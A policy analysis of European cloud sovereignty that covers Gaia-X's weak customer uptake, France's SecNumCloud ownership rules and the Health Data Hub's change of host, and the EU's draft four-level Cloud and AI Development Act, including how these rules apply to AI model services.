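In November, Gaia-X presented a catalogue of 600 services from 15 providers at its summit in Porto, a fifth of the number CISPE had mentioned four months earlier. Ulrich Ahle, who had succeeded Bonfiglio as chief executive, aimed for 1,000 services by the end of the year and 3,000 later. In June 2026, Gaia-X still gave the total as "600+".

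Level 3 services are scarcer still. ITdaily's *A Label for Sovereignty* reports that in November 2025 five companies, including OVHcloud and Cloud Temple from France and Seeweb from Italy, had nine in total. CISPE's secretary general, Francisco Mingorance, said there had been little time to award the labels and more companies were waiting. Seven months later there were 14 Level 3 services, about 2% of the catalogue. A ministry that insisted on Level 3 would have had some choice for basic computing, but nothing close to the range of Amazon's 200 or so services.

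The figures for data spaces should also be read with care. In *Gaia-X Lives*, a commentary defending the project, Ahle counted more than 180 "use cases" across Europe, among them Catena-X, Pontus-X and the Mobility Data Space. By June 2026 Gaia-X counted more than 200. But a use case can be anything from a funded experiment to a working business. At Porto, Ahle said that more than 150 projects were in preparation and that only "a handful" were operational and benefiting their users.

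Gaia-X's published progress figures cover services and use cases but not transactions or paying customers, which would be much better evidence of use. A catalogue entry takes a provider little effort and may never lead to a sale. If Catena-X's participants exchanged a million carbon figures a month, for example, it would be a successful data space even with only a few dozen members. Without such numbers, it is reasonable to conclude that Gaia-X has a working system of credentials and some real data exchange, but not that it has led many customers to combine or switch clouds.

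European providers' falling market share is poor evidence against Gaia-X, though critics often cite it. By the Commission's figures, most of the fall happened between 2017 and 2022, before the first clearing house was in use. Bonfiglio gives a steeper fall, from 26% to 10%, and places it between 2017 and 2020, when the association barely existed. The later stagnation in market share is more relevant, and shows at least that Gaia-X has not brought about the recovery its founders hoped for.

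By the autumn of 2026, Gaia-X was changing direction again. In El Español's *Ulrich Ahle (Gaia-X): "Los espacios de datos tienen que sobrevivir"* (2026), an interview published on 4 October, Ahle said the period of publicly funded pilots was over and called for data spaces that could survive without public money. Less than two weeks later, a press release in Daily Squib, *Gaia-X Announces Leadership Transition and Accelerates Industrialisation of Trusted Data Spaces* (2026), announced a change of leadership and a stronger focus on delivery. Gaia-X still attracted interest, and Leadersnet's *Gaia-X-Gipfel lockte 400 Teilnehmer aus über 30 Ländern nach Wien* (2026) reports 400 participants from more than 30 countries at the November summit in Vienna.

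But Gaia-X had scaled back its plans by 2026. A year earlier Thibault Kleiner, a director at the Commission, had said that the time had come to "scale up and federate our data spaces", as quoted in the European Commission's *Looking back at GAIA X Summit 2025* (2025). El Español's *Gaia-X relega su gran promesa de interconectar los espacios de datos* (2026) reported that Gaia-X had made this goal a lower priority, having already given up the large federated cloud. With EU recovery money exhausted, Gaia-X would spend 2027 deploying its existing technology and applying it to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf.

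### Why so few customers came

Ahle rejects the claim that Gaia-X failed. He writes that it "is not a hyperscaler and was never intended to be one", but a set of specifications, rules and checking tools that others can build with. He is right that the association never planned to own data centres, so critics were wrong to judge it as a European Amazon. His defence is weaker against what Gaia-X's own leaders and partners promised. Bonfiglio describes the goal agreed in 2020 as a federated cloud infrastructure that would turn the providers' fragmentation into a competitive advantage. Gaia-X could still fail to meet that goal if customers do not use its framework to combine services.

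Many critics blame the American members. Baur's *European ambitions captured by American clouds* (2026), published in *Information, Communication & Society*, examines the paradox of a project that set out to contest the dominance of foreign providers and then admitted them. In Baur's account, Gaia-X responded to its dependence on these companies by developing a hybrid form of governance, with political and private actors, and by pursuing sovereignty in a broad sense through "compliance by design", which means building the rules into the technology. This helps explain why Gaia-X ended up grading services, including those of the hyperscalers it had set out to challenge.

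Bonfiglio still defends the decision to admit them. He says competition rules required it, and that Europe had to beat its competitors rather than exclude them. But he complains that the association let lobbies inside and outside it remove or weaken requirements. He gives no examples in the interview, and he has reason to prefer an explanation that doesn't blame the strategy he led. His complaint is still plausible, because a company has little reason to help write rules that would make its customers leave.

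Level 3 partly tests this explanation, because American companies cannot obtain the label. If their presence had been the main obstacle, European providers might have been expected to do well in a category of their own, but they had only 14 services there after seven months. The American members may have delayed the label or weakened the rules on switching, but excluding them would not have created buyers.

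The lack of an agreed definition of sovereignty did more obvious damage at the start. Bonfiglio recalls that some members wanted a European hyperscaler, while others wanted lobbying for restrictions on American companies or a body that could write compulsory rules. The Commission never settled on a definition either. Members this divided will struggle to agree on what to build first, and Gaia-X's move from a federated cloud to data spaces and then to AI agents seems to have resulted from that. But the four grades that Gaia-X introduced largely avoid the disagreement, because each buyer can choose the one that matches its own idea of sovereignty. Once the grades were available, the missing definition was no longer a good explanation for the lack of customers.

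Slow governance also explains only part of Gaia-X's difficulties. Forrester described a project stuck in "bureaucracy, national interests, and blurred objectives", and the first Level 3 services came five years after the association was created. The delay hurt Gaia-X because customers signed long contracts with hyperscalers in the meantime. But a useful product can recover from a late start, and the clearing houses have existed since about 2023.

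The most convincing explanation is that nobody had to use Gaia-X and few had a financial reason to. Bonfiglio says that the Commission believed in the project but could not make it a mandatory standard, because Gaia-X was a private association. The association also had no budget to buy services for public bodies. Governments paid for pilots, such as a German mobility project and an EU-funded energy data space, but a pilot gives a provider a reason to join only while the grant lasts. Forrester wrote in 2023 that the real test would come when organisations spent their own money.

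That money also has to cover upkeep after the initial connection. Catherine Jestin, chair of the Gaia-X board and a senior manager at Airbus, pointed out at Porto that members of a data space must maintain the connecting software, the access controls and the contracts. If too few members share the cost, more of them leave and the rest pay more. Gaia-X has asked economists at Paris Dauphine University to work out how data spaces could pay for themselves. It would have been more useful to settle that question before the pilots.

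Airbus also shows why voluntary demand stayed low. Jestin said she loves working with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, though not for the most critical applications. Ahle estimated that American jurisdiction may be acceptable for 90% of companies' computing work. If so, companies have a strong reason to pay for Level 3 only for the remaining 10%, and they may prefer to keep that part on their own machines.

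CISPE wants buyers to require Gaia-X labels in their tenders, which would address this directly. A few large governments doing so would probably help more than another catalogue. Techzine's *The challenges for European data sovereignty* similarly reports that critics, including the think tanks European Centre for International Political Economy and Center for Data Innovation, expect Gaia-X and European cloud labels to remain largely symbolic unless they stimulate real market power.

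Even a binding standard with a large budget would not have filled the gaps in what European providers offer. Bonfiglio thinks that European companies can replace basic computing and storage, but that foreign companies dominate many of the more advanced tools for building software. Microsoft's advantage in email, file sharing and video meetings is that they come in one package. He believes that Europeans could assemble a rival package from existing programs such as Nextcloud and LibreOffice, but someone would have to make them work together. He would now split Gaia-X into a think tank that writes the standard and a company that builds and sells services. This is a sensible correction, because a standard can connect existing services but does not make anyone responsible for building the missing ones.

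### A common standard for AI models

For AI models, a standard could help most with the practical work of changing suppliers. Suppose a benefits office uses a model to summarise letters from claimants. A standard interface would fix how the office's software sends a letter and receives the summary, and how the model calls other programs, such as a search of the claimant's file. The office could then send its requests to another supplier without rewriting its software. Many suppliers already accept requests in a format that OpenAI introduced, which provides part of such a standard. The format spread without a certification scheme or clearing house because developers were already using it.

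Evaluation formats would be more valuable, because governments have done less about them. The office could keep several hundred old letters, with notes on what a good summary must contain, in a form that works with any model. If a supplier withdrew a model or changed its behaviour, staff could run the same letters through the alternatives and compare the results within a day. Offices could share tests for common tasks and keep private those that involve personal data. But the tests would have to measure what the office cares about, including tone, because a model might include every required fact and still describe claimants in a way the office would never accept from its staff.

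Standard logs would record each request and its accompanying instructions, the exact model version, the answer and any other programs the model used. With these records, an auditor could investigate a bad decision even after the office had left the supplier, and the office could replay old requests on a new model. The records would contain the letters themselves, which are sensitive, so the office would need to keep them on machines it controls.

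Gaia-X's rule about the weakest dependency would also be useful when a European company sells an assistant under its own name but passes every request to an American model. The assistant could not have a higher grade than the model service behind it. The Level 3 requirements on foreign control would still leave a gap. They concern data, ownership and continuity, so a European provider running a foreign developer's open-weight model could meet them all while knowing little about the values the developer had trained into it.

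Keeping the option to switch suppliers at any time also restricts an office to functions that all its possible suppliers offer, so it may have to give up whatever makes the best model better. This hardly matters for summarising letters, but an office looking for security flaws in a tax system might lose the capabilities it needs.

Federation only partly works for AI models. Ten cloud providers with a thousand servers each can together serve a customer who needs ten thousand, if the work divides easily. They could also run identical copies of an open-weight model, and a customer could move between them with almost no change in the answers. Ten weaker models, however, cannot be pooled into a frontier model in this way. They can check one another's work, which helps when they make different mistakes, but if none of them can do a task, connecting them through a common interface will usually not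 make it possible.

During the Fable 5 shutdown, a standard interface and a good set of tests would have let a customer move to another model the same day, but any work that only Fable 5 could do would still have stopped. A standard can't help customers move that work until someone trains another model that can do it.

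## SecNumCloud and protection from foreign law

Gaia-X attracted few customers, largely because nobody had to use it. France took a firmer approach with SecNumCloud, a set of security requirements for cloud services whose first applicable version dates from December 2016. A government agency decides which services meet the requirements. Since 2026, French ministries have had to choose an approved service when they hand their most sensitive data to a private cloud provider.

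### How a service qualifies

ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency, grants its formal approval, called qualification, to particular services rather than to everything a company sells. A provider can submit rented machines, a software platform, finished software or a combination, and must meet every requirement that applies to what it submits. It may still sell other services without approval, so a buyer has to check that the specific product is qualified.

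LSTI, a French company that evaluates applicants, describes a process with four milestones. ANSSI first decides whether to accept the application (milestone 0). The evaluators then draw up a plan, which an ANSSI official must approve. They inspect the service using a grid that lists the minimum checks for each requirement, record their evidence and any shortcomings, and send the results to ANSSI, which decides whether to grant the qualification. A qualification lasts at most three years, and LSTI says there is a surveillance audit every year.

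ANSSI's *Prestataires de services d'informatique en nuage (SecNumCloud)* (2022) sets out the requirements in 55 pages. They extend ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and cover areas such as staff selection, encryption of stored data, separation of networks, event logs and backups. Independent auditors try to break into the interfaces that customers use to manage the service. For finished software, they also read the source code of the security functions. The provider must commission a further review after any major change.

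The provider must store and process customers' data in the EU, and its administrators must work there. Support staff may work elsewhere if someone in the EU controls and supervises their access. The contract must follow the law of an EU member state and let customers take all their data with them in a documented form. If the service loses its qualification, customers can leave without penalty.

SecNumCloud protects customers better from outsiders than from the provider. ANSSI warns that the scheme relies on contractual promises, not strong technical guarantees, to stop the provider from reading customers' data. Customers who want stronger protection have to encrypt the data with keys they control.

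### The limits on foreign ownership

Version 3.2, published in March 2022, added the legal immunity requirement, which is meant to put the provider beyond the reach of non-European law. The provider must have its registered office, central administration and main establishment in the EU. No shareholder from outside the EU may hold more than 24% of its capital or votes, and all such shareholders together may not hold more than 39%. In a listed company, only shareholders who must declare their stakes under French law count towards these limits.

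Two invented companies show how the limits work. In both, each share carries one vote.

| Shareholder | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| French founders | 45% | 38% |
| German pension fund | 20% | 20% |
| American investment fund | 20% | 22% |
| Canadian investor | 15% | 12% |
| British investor | none | 8% |
| Total from outside the EU | 35% | 42% |

Company A passes, but Company B fails, even though Europeans own 58% of it and its largest foreign shareholder holds less than 24%. Company B would pass if the British investor sold 3% of the company to a European.

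Company A would still fail if its foreign shareholders had a contractual right to veto decisions or appoint most of the board. Indirect holdings count too, so if an American group owned the German pension fund, the foreign total would rise to 55%. The 39% limit probably comes from French company law, which presumes that a shareholder with more than 40% of the votes controls a company if nobody else has more.

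If a provider's supplier is from outside the EU, or is controlled by a non-EU company, it must have no technical way to obtain customers' data, including logs and users' identities. The provider also needs operating autonomy, as in Gaia-X's Level 3, and if its own skills are not enough, it must be able to get help from at least two other companies. The provider can do without this autonomy only where the supplier is itself qualified.

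These rules allow the use of American technology. In December 2025, ANSSI's *Décision de qualification d'un service* (2025) approved a cloud from S3NS, a subsidiary of the French defence company Thales that runs Google's technology. The decision attests that the service offers protection from non-European law. The published file bears the marks of DocuSign, an American electronic signature service, which is harmless for a public document but shows how routine dependence on American technology has become.

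The immunity is incomplete. The text does not require either of the two alternative suppliers to be European, so a provider could rely on two American companies and lose both to a single export control. The ownership limits also don't restrict where a provider does business. Latombe notes in *relative à la sécurisation des marchés publics numériques* (2026), a report for the National Assembly's law committee, that the CLOUD Act also applies to the American subsidiaries of foreign companies. A French provider with an office in Virginia would have to keep that office from reaching its French customers' data. ANSSI seems aware of this risk, because it requires providers to assess how far customers' data might be subject to non-EU law and to share the assessment on request.

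### Qualified services, their price and their buyers

In February 2026, 11 providers had a qualified service and 14 applications were pending, according to Latombe. At least three more providers have qualified since. LeMagIT's *SecNumCloud* (2026) reported on 1 September that Numspot had obtained approval for its rented machines. Ecritel followed later that month and Free Pro in December. This suggests there are about 14 providers, if none has lost its status. The number of services is higher, because OVHcloud has three.

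Many of these services are private clouds or other infrastructure reserved for a single customer, including Free Pro's product, OVHcloud's two older ones and a recent addition described in Le Monde Informatique's *Orange muscle son offre SecNumCloud*. OVHcloud's third service, which qualified in September, is a public cloud, where many customers share the machines. Customers pay for what they use, according to Compare the Cloud's *OVHcloud Earns France's Top Security Certification for Its Public Cloud Platform*.

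The range of qualified services still has gaps. Ecritel presents its backup service as the first qualified one on the market (Boero, *Ecritel décroche la qualification SecNumCloud de l'ANSSI*, 2026). If that is right, customers waited nearly ten years for a qualified version of an ordinary product. They could rent qualified storage and organise the backups themselves, but such extra work often leads buyers to choose a hyperscaler.

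Qualification can take more than two years, as it did for Free Pro, according to Boero's *Grande nouvelle pour Free Pro, qui décroche enfin le graal* (2026). One case isn't enough to estimate the average, but a wait that long is a serious obstacle for a small provider, which has to pay for the preparation before it can win any contract that requires the qualification.

Sovereign services are also "noticeably more expensive" than ordinary ones, in Latombe's words, though his report gives no percentage. Some of the difference is probably unavoidable, since reserved machines stand idle more often than shared ones and each provider spreads the cost of its audits over few customers. More customers would reduce the audit cost per customer.

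Demand for qualified services grew slowly while the label was voluntary for most buyers. According to the government's reply to Duby-Muller's written question, *Choix d'un cloud souverain pour les entreprises publiques stratégiques*, public bodies bought €84 million of cloud services through UGAP, the central purchasing body, in 2025, up from €52 million in 2024. Purchases of qualified services rose only from €20 million to €22 million, so their share fell from 38% to 26%.

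European companies received 69% of the 2025 total, but more than half of that money went to services without the qualification. Many public bodies apparently wanted a European supplier but saw no need to pay for the strictest protection. UGAP handles only part of public purchasing, and all these figures predate the legal obligation, so they are a poor guide to how large the market will become.

### From recommendation to legal duty

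The obligation began in July 2021 with a circular, an instruction from the prime minister to the administration, which told ministries to prefer cloud computing for new digital projects. Its Rule R9 required a qualified service, or a European equivalent, for especially sensitive data on a commercial cloud. This broad category could include citizens' personal data and economic data about French companies.

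A second circular narrowed the category in May 2023 by setting two conditions. First, the data must be especially sensitive, for instance because they are legally protected secrets or the state needs them for essential tasks. Second, a breach must be likely to harm public order, public safety, people's health or lives, or intellectual property. The addresses of protected witnesses meet both conditions. A civil servant's holiday requests are private, but a leak is unlikely to endanger anyone, so a ministry may keep them on an ordinary cloud.

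Article 31 of the SREN law, a digital law of 21 May 2024, made these conditions a statutory duty. The duty applies to ministries, state agencies (431 in the 2026 budget), certain public partnerships and the national health data platform. The law gave the government six months to issue a decree with the details, but it took almost two years.

The decree of 14 April 2026 took effect three days later. It named six partnerships, including the digital health agency and the registration system for social housing, and instructed ANSSI to set requirements in ten areas (Digital Policy Alert, *Decree No. 2026-272 on sensitive data protection in cloud services*). In August an order from Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu made version 3.2 of SecNumCloud compulsory (Boero, *La norme de sécurité SecNumCloud 3.2 devient obligatoire*, 2026). Ten days after the order took effect, OVHcloud announced the approval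 of its public cloud (Boero, *Le géant français OVHcloud décroche la prestigieuse qualification SecNumCloud*, 2026).

Projects already under way can get an exemption. The responsible minister grants it with the prime minister's approval and must publish it along with the reasons. If no suitable French offer exists, the exemption lasts a year and the minister can renew it. Once a suitable offer exists, the project has up to 18 months to move.

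Much therefore depends on what counts as a suitable offer. The 2023 circular called an offer acceptable if the ministry could tolerate its drawbacks or compensate for them. A ministry that prefers its American provider could argue for years that the drawbacks of other offers are intolerable, but it would have to do so publicly.

The duty may soon extend to larger local authorities under a bill that the National Assembly's law committee approved in February 2026. The Senate had excluded municipalities with fewer than 30,000 inhabitants after its rapporteur warned that small buyers often lack the expertise to apply such rules. A similar requirement already applies to private companies that run electronic invoicing platforms, which must choose a qualified provider if they use cloud hosting.

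### The Health Data Hub

The Health Data Hub is a state platform that gives researchers access to French health data. In 2019 the government chose Microsoft's Azure to host it, without a competitive tender. SecNumCloud existed by then but did not yet limit foreign ownership, so the government had no tested definition of a host that was safe from American law.

Critics objected that American authorities could demand the health records of tens of millions of people. The journalist Leo Marchandon reports that the French data protection authority, the CNIL, shared this concern and therefore refused to approve a permanent transfer of the full dataset to the platform.

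In 2020 the health minister, Olivier Véran, promised a new technical solution within 18 months, with a preference for European companies, but he did not deliver it. In a written question to the government, published by the Assemblée nationale, a deputy complained that the CNIL had agreed in December 2023 to let Microsoft host health insurance data, so the CNIL had evidently not ruled out Microsoft for every purpose.

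The SREN law then named the platform, and the government launched a tender. ActuIA's *AI and Health Data* listed OVHcloud, Outscale, NumSpot, Scaleway and Cloud Temple as credible candidates and gave summer 2026 as the date for the new system. In April 2026 the platform chose Scaleway, a French company, after comparing the bidders on more than 350 technical criteria. By then the new system was due between late 2026 and early 2027, more than four years after Véran's deadline.

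According to Compare the Cloud's *Scaleway picked as sovereign cloud host for France's Health Data Hub*, Scaleway was still seeking the SecNumCloud qualification when it won the contract, though it already had the separate certificate that French law requires for hosting health data. Mobile Europe's *Scaleway to replace Microsoft in hosting French Health Data Hub* concludes that the technical criteria seem to have counted for more than already having the qualification. Free Pro belongs to the same group, Iliad, but its December approval covers only its own private cloud.

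The choice fits the government's stated priorities. In a February 2026 circular, summarised by a law firm on Mondaq, Lecornu ranked digital sovereignty second among the aims of public digital purchasing, after operational performance. If Scaleway qualifies before it receives the records, it will matter little that it was chosen before qualifying. Otherwise, the best-known project under the new law will have to wait or depend on an exemption.

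The dispute hurt researchers, because the platform spent years without permanent access to the full dataset. The benefit is much harder to measure. No public evidence shows that an American authority ever sought the platform's data, and Microsoft denies ever disclosing a European administration's data. However, people cannot change their medical history after a leak, so a small risk may justify considerable expense. The government could have avoided much of the delay by settling its legal requirements before choosing a host.

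### The charge of protectionism

SecNumCloud gave the French state a definition of immunity from foreign law that auditors can check providers against. A buyer can check a shareholding against the scheme's 24% limit, whereas the Berlin Declaration offers nothing so precise. The scheme also gave providers a reason to invest, and around 14 have gone through its demanding process, with more waiting.

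One objection to the ownership limits is that they shut out American companies and leave the business to French ones. Olivia Richard, who examined the local authorities bill for the Senate, warned that its first version could discriminate by nationality, which European law and France's international trade commitments forbid. That version covered all public data and had no exemptions. The SREN law is easier to defend because it covers only data that meet both conditions.

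Defenders reply that ownership matters because a provider's exposure to foreign law depends on who owns it. A rule that only required servers to be in Europe would treat all companies alike, but Latombe points out that it would not protect data from an American order. Public buyers also cannot easily solve the problem one contract at a time, because procurement law allows security exceptions only in narrow circumstances. France sent a draft of the decree to the European Commission in January 2025, and neither the Commission nor any member state opposed it by the deadline. This is slight evidence that the decree is lawful, though a court could still disagree.

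The ownership rule fits its purpose only roughly. It treats a Norwegian or Swiss shareholder like an American one, whether or not Norwegian or Swiss law poses a similar threat. It also lets through a European company that does a lot of business in the United States. A more precise rule would depend on which foreign courts could give the provider orders, but it would be slower to apply and easier to dispute.

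SecNumCloud's requirement that providers offer customers an interface and basic support in French looks more protectionist than its ownership limits. It doesn't protect data from a foreign warrant, and it adds a cost for a Finnish or Portuguese provider. The requirement has a practical justification, because French officials need to understand the service, but each buyer could include it in its own contract.

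The software industry's arguments also deserve some weight. In its comments on the draft of version 3.2, the American trade association BSA (2021) praised SecNumCloud for building on internationally recognised, risk-based and voluntary standards. The ownership limits do not come from any such standard, and the scheme is no longer voluntary for the French state. If every EU country wrote its own version, a European provider would face up to 27 sets of audits. Those audits would hurt the European provider more than they would hurt Microsoft. The decree accepts an equivalent European certificate, but negotiations on a common scheme had stalled by early 2026 over the same question of foreign law.

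On balance, the security argument justifies the rule for a small amount of very sensitive data. The argument weakens as the rule extends to more data and smaller buyers, because the extra cost rises while the harm from a foreign warrant falls.

Legal immunity also leaves many ordinary risks in place. *Les enjeux de souveraineté des systèmes d'information civils de l'État* (2025), from the French audit court (Cour des comptes), describes a leak at FranceConnect, the login service that 43 million people use for French public services. FranceConnect runs in the customs administration's own data centre and keeps its backups in a qualified area at a commercial provider. A subcontractor nevertheless copied some user data to its own system without permission, and in March 2023 attackers stole data from that system, including the names of some users.

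### An AI model on a qualified host

A ministry's software can run on a qualified host and still call a closed American model through an API. Each request then goes to the supplier's machines, which the qualification does not cover. The supplier therefore keeps all four of its powers, including stopping the service and changing how the model behaves.

French law probably forbids ministries from sending their most sensitive data to an American model through an API. ANSSI defines cloud computing as easy access over a network to shared computing resources. API access fits that definition, so a ministry would need a SecNumCloud-qualified service for such data. A host could not simply add the American model to its qualified offer, because the model's supplier could obtain customers' data. Under this law, ministries can still use the model for all other data, which probably includes most of their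 everyday correspondence.

The supplier might instead install a copy of its closed model on the qualified host. If the copy had no connection back to the supplier, the supplier could no longer read the requests or change the model without the host's help. The licence would still give the supplier power over price and terms. The American order of June 2026 banned access by foreigners anywhere, so a similar order would seem to cover a French ministry's use of a copy in France. The host, a European company, might keep the model running, but it would risk a lawsuit from the supplier and American penalties.

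An open-weight model on a qualified host removes more of the developer's power. The developer cannot switch off the copy, receives none of the requests and has no say in what the host charges. An American court could order the developer to produce the ministry's data, but the developer would have none.

The host now has some of these powers instead. It can technically read the requests, as the supplier could under API access, but European law and the contract limit what it may do with them. The ministry can take its data and the weights to a competitor. If the data are sensitive, though, it can choose only among qualified hosts with enough suitable chips. SecNumCloud's autonomy rule concerns companies whose services the provider uses. It would not help a host whose American chip maker had to stop deliveries, although chips already installed would keep working.

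Hardly any of SecNumCloud applies to the model's behaviour. One clause requires the service to respect fundamental rights and the EU's values, including human dignity, equality and democracy. If a host sold a chatbot as a finished service, ANSSI could in principle ask whether its answers met this standard. But the clause does not explain how to assess this, except that the provider's ties to a foreign government may count. Its drafters probably had the provider's conduct in mind rather than a model's output.

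The rule on major changes could have more practical effect. A host may have to commission an independent review before replacing one model with another, if the replacement could affect the security of the service. This would protect a ministry from sudden changes but also keep it on an older model for longer. The reviewers would look for ways to break into the system, so they could approve a secure model that summarised asylum files less accurately than the old one.

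## European Union rules on cloud sovereignty

SecNumCloud binds only French public bodies, and a provider that sells across the EU may face different rules in each country. The EU first tried to solve this with a common security certificate, but that effort stalled. In June 2026, the European Commission proposed a law that would grade cloud services by their exposure to foreign control and specify which grade public buyers need.

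### The stalled certificate

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has been drafting the European Cybersecurity Certification Scheme for Cloud Services (EUCS). A provider that passed one assessment could use its certificate, graded basic, substantial or high, in all 27 EU countries.

Governments disagreed about whether the scheme should include a legal immunity requirement like SecNumCloud's, which would exclude American-owned providers however secure they were. France had pressed for European alternatives in cloud services for years. *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act* (Propp, 2026) names Germany, the Netherlands and Denmark among the free-market countries that frustrated France's plans. By 2026, Propp writes, most of these countries had come to agree with France. The Dutch government had just blocked an American takeover of the company that runs the national digital identity system, citing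 the CLOUD Act.

The Commission now argues that a cybersecurity certificate suits technical criteria but cannot settle concerns about sovereignty, which it wants to handle in a separate law. ENISA's certification scheme was still not adopted in June 2026, though the Commission announced that work on it would resume. The scheme should be easier to finish without the dispute over ownership. The industry body Eurosmart (2026) points out that certification and sovereignty assessments often rely on the same evidence, so separating them may create extra paperwork for providers.

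The Commission had also drawn up a Cloud Sovereignty Framework in 2025 and used it in one of its own tenders. The new law would go much further by binding every public buyer in the EU.

### Four assurance levels

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) is the draft Cloud and AI Development Act. It would create four assurance levels, each including the requirements of the levels below it. The Commission's *Annexes to the Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) set out the detailed criteria.

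| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First check | Provider itself | Outside auditor | Outside auditor | Outside auditor |
| Foreign-controlled provider | Allowed | Allowed with safeguards | Only from an associated country | Excluded |
| Staff | Support may come from abroad | Located in the EU | EU citizens | EU citizens |
| Foreign software | No special rule | Allowed with safeguards | Allowed with safeguards | No foreign control over its development |
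| Share of public contracts (estimate) | About 70% | 20% | Under 10% | About 1% |

The shares in the last row are the Commission's estimates, as Propp reports them.

A Level 1 provider needs an establishment in the EU and must keep its machines and customers' data there, unless the public body explicitly requires otherwise. European subsidiaries of American companies already meet most of these conditions, but one clause could be a problem for them. It requires a foreign-controlled provider to guarantee that its home country does not make it report software flaws to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them. China has such a rule, and Propp thinks some American reporting laws may also conflict with the clause. If so, a strict reading would exclude American companies from nearly all public contracts. A lenient reading seems more likely, because a strict one would be hard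 to reconcile with the Commission's reassurances about Level 1.

Level 2 is the most contested. A foreign-controlled provider can qualify if it prevents its home government from obtaining customers' data, interrupting the service or making it apply foreign sanctions. An American company can make access technically difficult, but its parent remains subject to American law. The annexes suggest that auditors ask for proof that the provider is legally as well as technically unable to comply with a foreign demand, and that it will tell the customer about every demand. A company that received a secret order under section 702 could not tell the customer about it.

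A strict reading of Level 2 would therefore exclude most American-owned services. But the list of evidence is only indicative, so an auditor could accept strong technical separation instead. The EU has tried before to make companies resist foreign law, through its blocking statute, which it used against American sanctions on Iran in 2018, and through a similar rule on data transfers. Propp notes that neither has proved very effective.

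Level 3 depends on who controls the company, meaning who has decisive influence over it. The draft sets no percentage limits like those in SecNumCloud. Auditors examine every owner with at least 5% of the capital or votes, along with veto rights, board appointments, loans and long-term supply contracts. Company B, the invented provider that failed the French test because foreigners held 42% of it, might pass here if no foreign shareholder controlled it, alone or by agreement with others. This test can catch influence that shareholdings do not reveal, but it is less predictable than a percentage limit, and the auditor who applies it works for the provider.

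European-owned providers can also face foreign demands for data. Canadian prosecutors have ordered OVHcloud to supply data, and the company acknowledges that it complies with the CLOUD Act. From Level 2 upwards, a European provider with a foreign subsidiary must therefore show that the subsidiary cannot reach European customers' data or instruct European staff to disclose it. This is stricter than SecNumCloud, which requires providers to assess that risk.

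At Level 4, no foreign company may control the software's development, including its security fixes. None of the four levels covers hardware, so even a Level 4 service could run entirely on American chips.

### Recognition across the EU

After the audit, the provider applies to the authority in the country where it has its main establishment. For many American companies that would probably be Ireland or Luxembourg. The authority has 60 days to assess the evidence, and the other countries then have 60 days to object. If none of them objects, the service is recognised in every EU country. A small or medium-sized company can skip this procedure for Level 1, because its own declaration is accepted throughout the EU.

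Suppose the Irish authority wants to recognise an American-owned service at Level 2 and France objects. If Ireland insists, France can refer the dispute to the Commission, whose decision is binding. A few such cases may well determine what Level 2 means. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, a study for the think tank Open Future, Warso and Irion (2026) worry that deciding these disputes exposes the Commission to geopolitical pressure. They would have an independent board of national authorities decide instead. Governments would also put pressure on a board, but Washington would find it harder to win a favourable ruling by offering lower tariffs.

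Under the draft, providers at Levels 2 to 4 must have their audit reviewed every year and report important changes, such as a new owner. Level 1 providers do not need the yearly review.

### Who decides which level a public body needs

Each government would assess the risks of its own public services, and the EU institutions would assess theirs. They would first identify activities that help preserve public order. These can be in security, defence, border control and justice, or in sectors that EU cybersecurity law treats as important, such as health, energy and public administration. They would then assign each activity to Level 2, 3 or 4 based on how sensitive the data are and what would happen if a foreign state obtained them or if the service stopped. All other public activities would fall under Level 1.

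The draft does not list which services belong at each level. A town library's catalogue would almost certainly be Level 1 and military planning Level 4, but an ambulance control room could reasonably be Level 2 in one country and Level 3 in another. To limit such differences, the Commission would prescribe the assessment method and could impose a different level if it found a government's choice inadequate.

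Governments would have to finish the first assessment within a year of the law's entry into force and repeat it every two years. If an assessment required a body to change providers, the body would have to move within 12 months. That deadline seems ambitious, given that the French Health Data Hub needed years to replace Microsoft.

A buyer can depart from the required level in three situations: no recognised service can do the job and no reasonable alternative exists, a similar tender in the past year attracted no suitable bids, or compliance would be disproportionately expensive. Propp expects the first exception to help the large American providers, since French authorities accepted in 2023 that only Microsoft could run the Health Data Hub. The buyer must justify an exception, but the draft does not limit how long it can last or require the buyer to publish its reasons. French law has both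 safeguards, and adding them to the European text would make the exceptions much harder to abuse.

The Commission could also buy cloud services and AI systems on behalf of national and local bodies, once it had an agreement with at least two member states. This would help a small town that has no specialist in cloud contracts. Public bodies could share spare computing capacity at cost through a separate network, the EuroCloud Federation.

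### Associated countries

A provider under foreign control can reach Level 3 if the Commission recognises its home country as an associated country. The country must meet six conditions:

- The Commission has found that it protects personal data adequately.
- It cannot use its control over a provider to obtain non-personal data in conflict with EU law.
- It cannot make a provider interrupt or degrade its service, or apply sanctions that have no basis in European law.
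- It has no measures that impede the supply of the provider's most advanced technology.
- Its market is open to European cloud services.
- It gives European-controlled services equivalent access to its public contracts.

The United States meets the first condition at least in part, because the 2023 arrangement covers personal data sent to certified American companies. It seems to fail the third, given its sanctions on the International Criminal Court. The order against Anthropic's models, issued nine days after the Commission published the draft, is a clear example of what the fourth condition rules out. Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* argues that the order did more for the sovereignty agenda than any policy paper could have. Washington lifted the order within weeks but still has the powers it used to issue it.

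Friendlier countries might also struggle to qualify. The Commission discussed its plans with Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, which all have their own sanctions and export controls. If having such powers disqualified a country, hardly any would qualify. The Commission will probably have to judge how each country is likely to use them, which leaves it considerable discretion. Irion and Warso want it to consult the public first and publish its reasoning on each condition. Eurosmart wants regular reviews, whereas the draft requires the Commission to reconsider only when it learns that a country no longer qualifies.

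### When an AI service counts as a cloud service

Under recital 10 of the draft, a cloud service includes on-demand access to an AI system that someone else hosts and operates remotely. The service covers only the delivery of the system, not the system itself or its underlying model.

A ministry is therefore buying a cloud service when it uses a chatbot that runs on the supplier's machines, but not when it installs an open-weight model on its own machines. If it installs the model on rented machines, the machines are a cloud service but the model isn't part of that service.

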